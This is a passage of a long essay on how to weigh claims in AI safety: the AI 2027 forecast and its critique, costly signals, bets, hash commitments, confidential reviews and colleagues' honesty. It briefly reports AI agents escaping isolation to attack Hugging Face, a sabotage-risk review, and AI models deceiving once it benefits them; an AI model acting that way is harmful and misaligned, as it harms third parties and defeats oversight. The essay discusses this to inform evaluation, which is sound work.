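Kulveit applied the argument to the long disagreement between Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky about AI risk. He thought much of it came down to taste, and a newcomer was like a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position. Another commenter objected that grandmasters have won many games, so anyone can check their expertise, and they have constantly practiced correcting their intuitions. Nobody has had that kind of practice at preventing a superintelligence from taking over. Kulveit answered that people could look at past research and at who first made good arguments. Such a record shows who is original and thinks well, but as Garfinkel had pointed out about Yudkowsky, it is weaker evidence of whose probabilities to trust.

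Another worry was that people would switch between defences. They can appeal to intuition and track record when someone asks for their argument, then say that only the argument matters when someone criticises their track record. Listeners can guard against this by asking in advance whether a claim rests on an argument or on intuition and track record.

### Twenty years of doubt about a crystal

Skills that people can't write down also cause trouble in physics. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Harry Collins (2001) studied a measurement from Moscow State University. Scientists there made a small cylinder of sapphire vibrate and timed how long the vibrations took to die away. The longer they last, the higher the crystal's "quality factor", or Q. The Moscow group reported a higher Q than any Western group measured until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later.

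Collins, a sociologist who did fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, the know-how that doesn't get into published papers. For example, an experimenter has to hold the crystal with something that absorbs almost none of its energy, and doing this is partly an art. Collins stressed the importance of personal contact between scientists.

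The case supports Kulveit, because a sceptic who went only by what others could reproduce would have doubted a correct result for two decades. When a skill is hard to pass on, other people's failures are weak evidence against the person who claims to have it. But the doubt ended because scientists elsewhere eventually got the crystal to ring. An AI safety researcher with good taste in experiments can earn trust the same way, because the experiments will either work or fail. A researcher with a strong feeling about how superintelligence will behave has no comparable results to show yet.

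### What a critic found in AI 2027

*AI 2027* showed far more of its reasoning than most forecasts do. It came with five research supplements and the code for its simulations. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a very long critique of one part, the model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder". This means an AI that can do any coding task that the leading company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply.

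The simpler of the model's two versions starts from a measurement by METR. An AI's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it can complete 80 per cent of the time. The authors started from a horizon of 15 minutes and gave a weight of about 45 per cent to a "superexponential" curve. On this curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

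4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. A Reddit user changed that length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder, though the median was 2035. The authors also treated the 10 per cent as certain, even though the results depend heavily on it.

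Titotal found other problems by running the model backwards. The model included a speed-up from AI helping with AI research, and it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the authors had estimated elsewhere that AI tools made only a 3 to 30 per cent difference. The authors had also shared a graph as their prediction, but it didn't come from the model. Lifland compared it with real runs of the simulation and agreed that it didn't represent them.

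The more complicated version began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The authors described fitting a curve to AI systems' scores on it, but the simulation didn't use the curve. Each forecaster had typed in an estimate instead. Publishing their reasoning makes critics easier to correct too. Titotal called the description a falsehood, then apologised after finding the estimates in a table, but still thought the description was misleading.

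Perhaps the most serious criticism was that the data were consistent with very different futures. Titotal drew two curves that fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

### What the authors changed

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each, and replied at length in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The strange result for 2022 came from a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI was supposed to make research 1.87 times as fast, but the code used 3.06. Correcting this made the median date nine months later.

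After all the corrections, including Johnson's and a few of the authors' own, the median date for a superhuman coder in Lifland's version of the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30. In their first reply, in June, the authors had said that titotal's criticisms did not significantly change their overall median. They later crossed this out and wrote that the change might be significant after all.

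They kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more weight. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with finite computing power and better algorithms, the horizon must at some point grow faster than an exponential. They also argue that very long projects all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year task needs to learn relatively little to manage a two-thousand-year one. They replied to the point about nanoseconds by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think doublings are slower for less capable systems.

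The last reply is fair, but the main argument shows only that the curve must steepen eventually, not that it starts to at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. He acknowledged in the response that, by his intuitions, their formula was too aggressive at short horizons. They kept it because they hadn't found a better one that was equally simple.

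### More trustworthy, or only easier to criticise?

Publishing the AI 2027 timeline model clearly improved it, since outsiders found most of the errors whose correction moved the forecast by more than two years. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that people get criticism this good by posting a wrong answer at length. If the forecasters had announced "2027" and kept their reasons private, those errors would probably still be there.

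But publishing the original forecast did not make it more accurate. Almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, and many of them may have assumed that someone had checked the code. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author ran the code before titotal's critique appeared and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the other faults. The forecasters said that hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario, but one of them later explained that almost none of the reviewers had looked at the timelines write-up, and that the team had put perhaps 5 per cent as much effort into the model as into the story.

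Detail can therefore persuade people of more than it supports. A commenter on Muehlhauser's guide warned that writers can make a bad argument look rigorous by adding citations they expect nobody to check. *AI 2027* doesn't seem to have been written with any such intent, but some readers felt misled. One said that a curve experienced forecasters had found to match their intuitions was a completely different kind of evidence from a trend that pointed to 2027 by itself. This reader gave the forecasters' intuitions some weight but had never relied on the technical part.

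Kokotajlo says he based his original median of 2027 on a cruder version of the model and on other arguments. By his account, the authors used the later model mainly as a check, and would have rewritten the story if it had made 2027 look implausible. The later model also helped persuade him to move his own median to 2028, so it wasn't just a justification made up afterwards. But refuting the whole model would not refute all his reasons for expecting AGI soon.

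Lifland agreed that perhaps the write-up should have said prominently that it relied on many debatable choices. He had hesitated to do so because he feared people outside the community would dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. Titotal wanted people to stop basing life decisions on such models and to look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that people have to guess anyway in decisions such as whether to start law school, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

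That is true for someone who knows how much of the model is guesswork. The authors have since made this easier to find out by releasing a new model whose assumptions readers can change. When one reader set each doubling of the time horizon to be as hard as the last, the predicted date for an automated coder moved to 2042.

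## How can a claim be backed without being published?

*AI 2027* could publish its code so that strangers could find the bugs. A researcher whose evidence has to stay secret can't do this, but can still back a claim by giving up something valuable, accepting a bet, sealing the claim now and opening it later, or letting an outsider see the evidence and report only a verdict.

### Giving something up

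A costly signal is an act that would be a large sacrifice for someone who does not believe the claim. If a researcher gives up a fortune to warn that a company is building something deadly, listeners can be fairly sure that the researcher believes the warning.

A colleague's sacrifice can show little more than that they believe their claim. Suppose a colleague lies occasionally, so that their claim raises a hearer's belief from 10 per cent to 24 instead of 40. A sacrifice large enough to rule out lying would raise it to 40. Even a larger sacrifice couldn't raise it further, because the colleague might still be honestly mistaken, and people who are mistaken will sacrifice as much for their beliefs as people who are right.

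Daniel Kokotajlo risked a sacrifice of this kind when he left OpenAI in April 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, describes the choice departing employees faced. OpenAI threatened to take back their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) or make it impossible to sell if they refused to sign the exit agreement. If they signed, they promised not to criticise the company and accepted unlimited liability for any harm a later remark did to its finances or reputation. The post concludes that most of them probably signed.

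Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, that it was the vast majority of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it. He lost none of it. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and it promised to drop the clause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed not to have known about the agreements. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had the equity. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours accurately describes him as having risked millions.

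Although he kept the money, his refusal is no weaker as a signal, because he expected to lose it when he refused. At the time, he wrote that the equity he "gave up" was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing also left him free to criticise OpenAI, so people need not wonder whether a contract shaped his later opinions of it. However, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could not show everything he had seen.

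One of Kokotajlo's factual claims could later be checked. He said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed after an investigation by the New Yorker that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Anyone who in 2024 believed Kokotajlo, who had $1.7 million at risk, over the company's spokesman would have been right about the model. But this claim was about a past event, so it is little help in assessing his estimate, in the same interview, of a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

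The exit agreements also made other people's silence harder to interpret. A former employee who had nothing bad to say about OpenAI might have been content or might have signed one. Members of the field argued about what to do. One had signed ordinary confidentiality agreements with OpenAI at least three times, once in order to give a talk there, and saw nothing wrong with those. But this person thought that anyone who had secretly promised not to criticise a company should be barred from jobs in which people might take their silence as approval. Another suggested that people list the agreements they have signed on their forum profiles. This would take little effort and would let others know when a person's silence is uninformative, except where an agreement forbids people to mention that it exists.

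Others wanted funders to repay some of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, to make it easier for the next person to refuse. That might well be worth the money, but it would also weaken the signal, because a person who expects to be repaid is risking much less.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its employees must stay for six before any equity vests. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly. It would have been easier for Coxon to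 wait two more months and own his Anthropic equity, just as it would have been easier for Kokotajlo to sign rather than risk equity he already owned.

Public attention can make up for part of such a loss. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Nothing suggests that he resigned to get attention, but someone who sees many such resignations should take into account that they now make people famous.

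Coxon made two claims that need different evidence. The first was about his colleagues' beliefs. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and then admit to fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Other insiders can confirm this by speaking publicly, and some did. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly backed some of his assertions. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, said under his own name that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's second claim was that AI could kill everyone, and neither his resignation nor Hubinger's agreement adds any argument for that.

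Critics complained that Coxon had given outsiders nothing to check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, praised him for giving up his equity but wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The journalist Ian Krietzberg pointed out that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. This admission makes him more believable. It also means he was making a forecast, which listeners have to assess like any other.

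### Betting on it

A speaker who bets on a claim loses the stake if it turns out false. A bet also shows how likely the speaker thinks the claim is, more exactly than a resignation does. Someone who stakes $12 to win $88 will gain on average only if the chance of winning is above 12 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, and in a 2021 discussion they looked for something to bet on. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. They could have bet at the midpoint of 12 per cent, with Yudkowsky staking $12 against Christiano's $88. Each would then have expected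 to gain $4 on average by his own estimate.

They staked reputation instead. If Yudkowsky won, he would receive "1 bit of epistemic credit". A bit is a factor of two, and he had given the event twice Christiano's probability. If an AI won gold, an onlooker who had thought the two men equally good guides to AI progress should therefore consider Yudkowsky twice as likely as Christiano to be the better one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky had given it 84, a ratio of only 1.1.

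Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. Christiano had said beforehand that he endorsed this sort of arithmetic in general, but that it would be reasonable not to update much either way because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. A reader had also wished for an event that Yudkowsky considered well over 50 per cent likely, and I think the reader had a point. Yudkowsky had committed himself only to a probability of 16 per cent or more. If one man had said 80 per cent and the other 20, either result would have shifted the odds between them by a factor of four.

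Christiano expected to learn at least as much from the event as from who had predicted it. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which also doubles the odds. People who discuss a bet afterwards often confuse these two lessons, but an AI's success at mathematics is evidence about AI whether or not anybody bet on it.

A good bet also needs terms that both sides will still accept after one of them has lost. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another wager on the same contest. The two parties took most of their conditions from a public forecasting site, dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source, and named Zvi Mowshowitz as judge to settle any disagreement about the result. Michael Vassar, who had taken the other side of the bet, asked the author by email how winning such bets could lead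 people to change their minds. Onlookers who made no prediction have lost nothing and can always say they expected the result. Christiano's approach of stating in advance what he would conclude from each result is probably the best answer available, but it works only on people willing to do the same.

Bets on catastrophe are much harder to set up, because the person who predicted it can't collect if AI kills everyone. The usual solution is to pay that person first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

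This arrangement is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives, so it reveals little about what he believes. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 elsewhere at 2 per cent a year above inflation. After thirteen years he would owe about $129. Under Caplan's terms his expected repayment is $200 times the chance of survival, which is less than $129 only if the chance of doom is more than about 35 per cent. But if his other option was a loan at 5.5 per cent above inflation, he would owe about $200 either way, and Caplan's terms would suit him even if he thought the chance of doom was tiny. An outsider who doesn't know what rate he could get elsewhere can't tell which case applies. Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will be able and willing to pay in 2030.

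Instead of betting on an AI takeover itself, people can bet on earlier events, but only if the two sides disagree about those events. Someone who thinks AI will look ordinary until shortly before it takes over may make the same predictions as the optimists for every year in which a bet could still be paid.

Secret evidence makes betting harder still. Suppose an employee of an AI company offers to bet that an unreleased model will pass some test. Colleagues who suspect that the employee has seen the results should refuse, because they would be betting against someone who knows the answer. They can learn something from the offer, but if everyone is expected to refuse, the employee risks nothing by making it, so a bluffer could make it too.

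### Sealing a claim and opening it later

A researcher who can't reveal a claim now can still prove later what it was. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its string or to find two texts that give the same string.

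1. The researcher writes the claim out in full, with a name and a date. For example, "Company A's next model will score 83 per cent on test B before June 2027."
2. The researcher adds a long string of random characters. Without it, anyone who guessed the form of the sentence could try all 101 whole percentages in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.
3. The researcher runs the whole text through the hash function and posts the 64 characters in a public place that records the date.
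4. When it is safe to do so, the researcher publishes the text and the random characters.
5. Anyone can run them through the same function. If the result matches the posted string, the researcher had written exactly this text by the date of the posting.

Scientists had the same need long before computers. In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as an anagram that he intended to unscramble later. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars. The same letters can spell several sentences, so a dishonest astronomer could wait and then choose which discovery to claim, but a modern hash prevents this.

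Someone can still cheat by sealing many claims and opening only one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A person who knows none of the answers could seal every set, wait until the answers are known, and open the one that got all ten right. The mathematics would be sound and the record would look perfect, but it would not be evidence that the person knew anything, because this method is certain to produce a perfect record.

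To stop a researcher from revealing only the commitments that turned out right, colleagues can count the ones that stay sealed. The researcher can post all commitments in one place, number them, and promise to open every one by a certain date, and colleagues can treat any left unopened as failures. This works less well if the researcher can post under several names, so colleagues should give more credit for a commitment they knew about beforehand than for one the researcher finds in an old thread after the event.

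Sealing could give researchers who keep their work secret something like a track record. Suppose a researcher seals an idea for making AI more capable instead of publishing it, and a company announces the same idea three years later. The researcher can then open the seal at no further risk and show colleagues that the secret was real and that the worry about it was reasonable. An institute that withholds most of its results, as MIRI decided to do in 2018, could seal each one with little effort. But an idea that nobody else finds may have to stay sealed for good, and researchers have little reason to open the seals on ideas that went nowhere. A hash also shows only what a sealed argument was, not whether it is correct.

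### Letting someone else look

In a confidential review, a reviewer sees the secret material and reports whether it supports the claim, without revealing the material itself. Colleagues then have to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of the researcher's.

Open Philanthropy's assessments of MIRI show how much can depend on one reviewer. In 2016, when MIRI still published its work, Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's papers. They were mostly unimpressed. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy compared this work to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it valued MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the risks of AI.

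A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it had received a very positive review of MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It didn't name the reviewer, but described them as a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom at least one of its close advisers considered outstanding and whom the wider field also regarded highly. It said it had not previously found anyone fitting this description who was so enthusiastic, and that it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review.

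Anyone could read the paper, but the reviewer's identity was secret, so outsiders could not check whether the reviewer had friends at MIRI or had been wrong about similar work. Readers had to rely on Open Philanthropy's description, though they could trust it a little more than usual because Open Philanthropy also disclosed that other reviewers had been less impressed. The review covered only one mathematical result, so its praise could not show that the new line of research MIRI began the same year, and later made secret, would work.

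METR reviews claims that AI companies make about their own models. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and gave METR a version without the redactions in the public one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. This is more informative than a bare endorsement, because readers learn that reviewers who had seen the redacted passages still accepted the conclusion, and which public arguments those reviewers considered weak.

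METR can also publish findings that embarrass a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. A reviewer that publishes findings like these is more believable when it later reports something favorable.

People weighing a private review should ask who chose the reviewer and who pays. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies decide whether to give it access to their models, and a reviewer who upsets a company may not be invited back. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, was deciding whether to spend its own money, so it had good reason to want an accurate answer.

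Whether a company can silence a reviewer matters at least as much. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR for it. METR said it had not changed its conclusions as a result. Readers have only METR's word for this, but without the disclosure they would not have known that OpenAI could have influenced the report.

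A company's veto over publication does less damage if everybody knows that a review is under way. Suppose a reviewer would approve 90 per cent of safe models and 15 per cent of dangerous ones, and the company suppresses every bad verdict. If the public knows that the company has commissioned exactly one review, silence is evidence of danger, because it would follow 85 per cent of reviews of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of reviews of safe ones. If the company can commission reviews secretly, silence means very little, and a good verdict may be the best of several. Companies could therefore make their reviews much more convincing by announcing each one before it starts.

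In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to embedding outside evaluators, a closer check than a review of finished documents. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Seventeen days later both companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

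An evaluator who works inside a company may notice things that would never reach a written report, such as a test that staff quietly dropped or a worry that one team keeps raising. But the evaluator also works alongside the staff every day and may come to share their view of what is normal. The earlier questions still apply, especially the one about silence. If the evaluator finds something alarming and the company can forbid publication, outsiders will hear nothing. They will also have no reason to be suspicious, because a permanent evaluator has no report due that could go missing. A public statement due on a fixed date, even one that says only "no serious concerns" or "serious concerns", would solve much of this problem.

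### Rules for keeping a secret

All these methods depend on the researcher choosing to use them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code that would require researchers to justify what they withhold. Secretive organisations tend to hide the evidence for a safety claim along with the details that would help someone build or misuse a system, and Navaie wanted to separate the two. Navaie compared this to how drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial protocols and side effects.

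The code offers four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the researcher releases | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and results | Anyone |
| Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, attack details or model weights, and with a logged reason | Anyone, except for the missing parts |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted people who try to repeat or break the result | Those people |
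| Delayed release | The fact that something is secret and why, with the material to follow when the risk falls | Nobody yet |

A committee including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and at least one outside expert would have to approve each restriction. They would write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level they had chosen, and when they would reconsider. Omitting any of these would be reason enough to refuse the restriction. The members would then sign a public log entry that named the kind of material withheld and the date for reconsidering it. Anyone could appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members had not taken part in the first decision.

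The code would have helped with Larks's worry that paying for secret work attracts charlatans, because a charlatan would need several other people to sign a false statement under their own names. Donors would also have known roughly how many results MIRI was withholding and of what kind. But MIRI kept dull results private too, so the paperwork would have been heavy. A log entry can also reveal useful information. If a well-known group records that it is withholding a new training method, competitors learn that there is one to look for.

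The committee also has a weakness, because a company could fill it with its own employees when the claim is a lesser one. Companies may use their internal safety team in place of the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, and the safety reviewer has to be independent of the study but not of the company. Navaie still requires a named external reviewer when the claim is that a method reduces catastrophic risk, or when someone will use it to justify releasing a model. A forecast or an insider's impression would probably count as exploratory work. Under the code, the author of such work has to do little more than label conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose any conflicts of interest.

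Navaie expects people to try to satisfy the rules without changing what they do, and proposes defences against this. Authors would publish hashes of their important files, so that nobody could swap them unnoticed before an audit. For the most serious claims, a lottery would choose which ones an outside team must try to reproduce or break, so that a laboratory could not offer only its strongest work. Navaie also recognises that a company that adopts the code alone will be slower than its rivals, and therefore wants conferences to make compliance a condition of acceptance, and funders to set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

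To show that the code is needed, Navaie ran a pilot on ten alignment papers. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of alignment papers that cite such a check runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. If the true share were 27.8 per cent, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen papers cited one would be about 4 per cent. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations properly.

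I would put less weight on the zero than Navaie does. Navaie coded the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The measure also counts only checks that a paper itself cites, so it misses any replication done after the paper appears, which is when other teams usually attempt one.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the whole code, and a second person independently scored three of them. They agreed on 83 per cent of the 24 scores. Navaie reports that independent verification was "near zero" in every group of papers, but the scores in the paper average about 0.6 out of 2, where 1 means that the authors checked their own work thoroughly but no one else did. That description fits much alignment research and is less alarming than "near zero". Navaie calls the pilot indicative and is now scoring at least 30 papers, with a second coder from outside.

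## What happens when a colleague's honesty is in doubt?

A confidential reviewer can judge a secret result only from the files the researcher hands over. If the researcher leaves out the failed experiments, even an excellent reviewer may approve the result. Most ways of backing a claim therefore depend partly on its author's honesty, which is separate from the author's skill.

Suppose an honest researcher's projects always take about twice as long as the researcher estimates. When this researcher says six months, a funder can plan for twelve. A dishonest researcher gives whatever estimate will get the project approved. If the funder starts doubling the estimates, the dishonest researcher can promise three months instead of six. No correction will work for long, because the estimate depends on what the funder will accept rather than on how long the work will take.

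People tend to confuse a colleague's reputation for honesty with their reputation for competence. They may believe someone's account of a private meeting because that person has been right about AI for years, although someone can be right about AI without being especially honest. A careless mistake can also give someone a reputation for lying.

### "Fibbers' forecasts are worthless"

In 2004, during the debate over the case for the Iraq war, the writer Dan Davies argued that if you doubt a forecaster's integrity, you can't use the forecast at all, even as a starting point. He based this on case studies from business school. In case after case, people who wanted a project had made inaccurate forecasts about it, and it was futile to try to "shade" a dishonest forecast down to something realistic. An accounting class had also taught him that good ideas don't need many lies told about them to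 win public support.

A LessWrong member later applied this to AI companies. The member admired how people on the site try to take arguments seriously whoever makes them. But a manager or a voter often has to decide whether someone should run a project, or whether to act on that person's word about something nobody else can check. Both decisions depend on whether the person tells the truth.

"Worthless" is too strong for most colleagues. In the earlier example, the colleague who sometimes lied asserted 32 per cent of false claims, through honest mistakes as well as lies, but their word still raised a hearer's belief from 10 per cent to 24. Davies's rule fits a person who would make the claim whether or not it was true. Even that person's word is informative when it goes against their own interest, as when they tell donors that a project has failed.

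A record of lying is also stronger evidence of dishonesty than a clean record is of honesty. The LessWrong member made this point about AI models, which might tell the truth for a long time and then deceive people once doing so benefits them. A person can do the same, so years of honesty about small matters don't show what someone will say when a company's future depends on the answer.

Suppose a researcher whom colleagues have caught lying publishes a proof that a popular safety method can't work. If every step is on the page, colleagues can check the proof themselves, and the author's character makes no difference to whether it is valid. If they refused to read it, they might go on using a method that fails.

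Most arguments in AI safety are less complete than a proof. They include reports of experiments, and their authors choose which experiments to mention. A reader can set aside every claim that rests on the author's word and check whether the conclusion still follows.

When a colleague may be lying, the reader also has to check the work differently. Random spot checks work well on careless authors, whose errors are scattered throughout the text, but a liar may need only one false claim. If a report contains 100 claims and one is a lie, ten random checks will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and a careful liar will put it where it is hardest to check. It is better to start with the claims the conclusion most depends on, and to ask what the author might have left out.

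### Is the field less honest than others?

In November 2025 a LessWrong member said they were proud to belong to the AI safety community as long as it kept its high standards of integrity. Another member replied that the community didn't have particularly much integrity. A third asked the second to compare it with nine other groups, including political parties, university departments, religions and the US military.

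The sceptic thought that people dealing with the AI safety community were more likely to meet someone actively plotting to mislead them than in almost any of these groups. Only AI companies and the US military called for more caution. (The sceptic added that about half the community works for AI companies, so the two rankings are hard to separate.)

The sceptic was comparing how much effort people put into deceiving a particular listener. Politicians and priests may repeat false claims all day without planning carefully how to change one person's mind. The sceptic thought people in AI safety were unusually capable and determined, so those who did deceive were better at it. The sceptic also thought many of them shared intense beliefs and a crude form of consequentialism, on which a good enough result justifies a lie. Another participant called the comparison a "wild claim", taking it to mean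 roughly that AI safety researchers say more false things than politicians do, which would sound absurd.

The main example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The sceptic said that while FTX was giving money away, many people started projects on dubious premises to appeal to it.

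One objector had spent ten years in the community and could not remember seeing anyone make extensive plans to manipulate other people's beliefs. The objector's own organisation planned how to explain AI risk to policymakers and tested its explanations on volunteers, but it tried to state its real beliefs and uncertainties. The sceptic answered that many people did this kind of planning without being honest. The objector then pointed out that FTX and the one other organisation they had discussed were notorious outliers, and did not show that the practice was routine. The sceptic agreed that the examples did not show how typical such behaviour was.

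Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement. Ten years without seeing a plot is weak evidence, because plotters hide their plans from honest people. Anyone who has dealt closely with a scandal is also likely to overestimate how common scandals are. An outsider could learn more by picking 100 dated promises from AI safety organisations and 100 from university departments, and counting how many each group had kept. This would miss lies that were not promises, but it would test both groups in the same way.

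Another participant thought self-deception was the bigger problem. People stop questioning a claim when they notice it would help their cause. The sceptic agreed that this happens a lot but thought it was more common elsewhere. Self-deception is particularly hard for listeners to deal with, because costly signals such as resignations and bets can't expose it.

### The critique of Conjecture

Conjecture is a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in late 2021 to work on alignment. In June 2023 anonymous authors published a long critique of the company on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought its research was poor and had concerns about the character and trustworthiness of Leahy, its chief executive.

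One of their examples dated from 2019, when Leahy, then an undergraduate, announced that he had replicated GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI had not yet released. His model turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2. Leahy later said publicly that the code he used to measure its performance was faulty and that he had mixed his test data with his training data. He had also tested the model only halfway through training, because he "got cold feet" and acted rashly. The critics said he had overstated his accomplishment and shown a lack of care about making accurate claims. They gave him credit for admitting the mistake and called even a partial replication impressive for an undergraduate.

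Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece". They said it treated Leahy's mistakes as signs of low integrity even though he had publicly admitted them, and that it included nothing positive about him. The critics then softened the tone and made it clearer that he had admitted the mistakes.

The GPT-2 episode is better evidence about Leahy's competence than about his honesty. Faulty code and mixed data are ordinary errors. Leahy was careless to announce a result before testing the finished model, but he also published his training code, which someone trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do.

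A more serious allegation was that Leahy told different audiences what they wanted to hear. An experienced safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. The critics had also heard that Conjecture exaggerated its standing in the field when speaking to governments. They gave no details because their sources had asked for confidentiality. Conjecture replied that it couldn't respond properly to private conversations whose details the critics had obscured.

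A commenter with no stake in the company had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of extinction. The critics answered that they also had several sources. They claimed only that the pitch made products seem to be the main purpose, not that he had hidden his safety plans. When they asked how close the commenter's sources had been to the negotiations, the commenter couldn't say.

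Both sides therefore relied on people readers could not question. Their accounts might all be true, since a company that hopes to pay for safety research by selling products can talk mostly about products to investors and mostly about research to researchers. Whether this misled anyone depends on exactly what the company said, and the documents investors saw would settle more of the dispute than another anonymous source.

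Conjecture's secrecy policy made Leahy's honesty matter more. According to the critics, he was the only person with access to every secret project, and staff might not know that some projects existed. Even a sincere employee could therefore vouch only for the parts of the company they knew about.

The commenter also thought that publicly advising people not to work at Conjecture required extremely strong evidence. Rohin Shah disagreed, because people recommend workplaces all the time and nobody asks them for proof. If only critics have to prove their case, newcomers will hear mostly praise. The commenter came to accept that advice for and against working somewhere should meet the same standard. That is right for career advice, but a false claim that a named person misleads people can do lasting harm, so making such a claim requires stronger evidence than advising against a workplace.

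### What Anthropic's leaders said about the frontier

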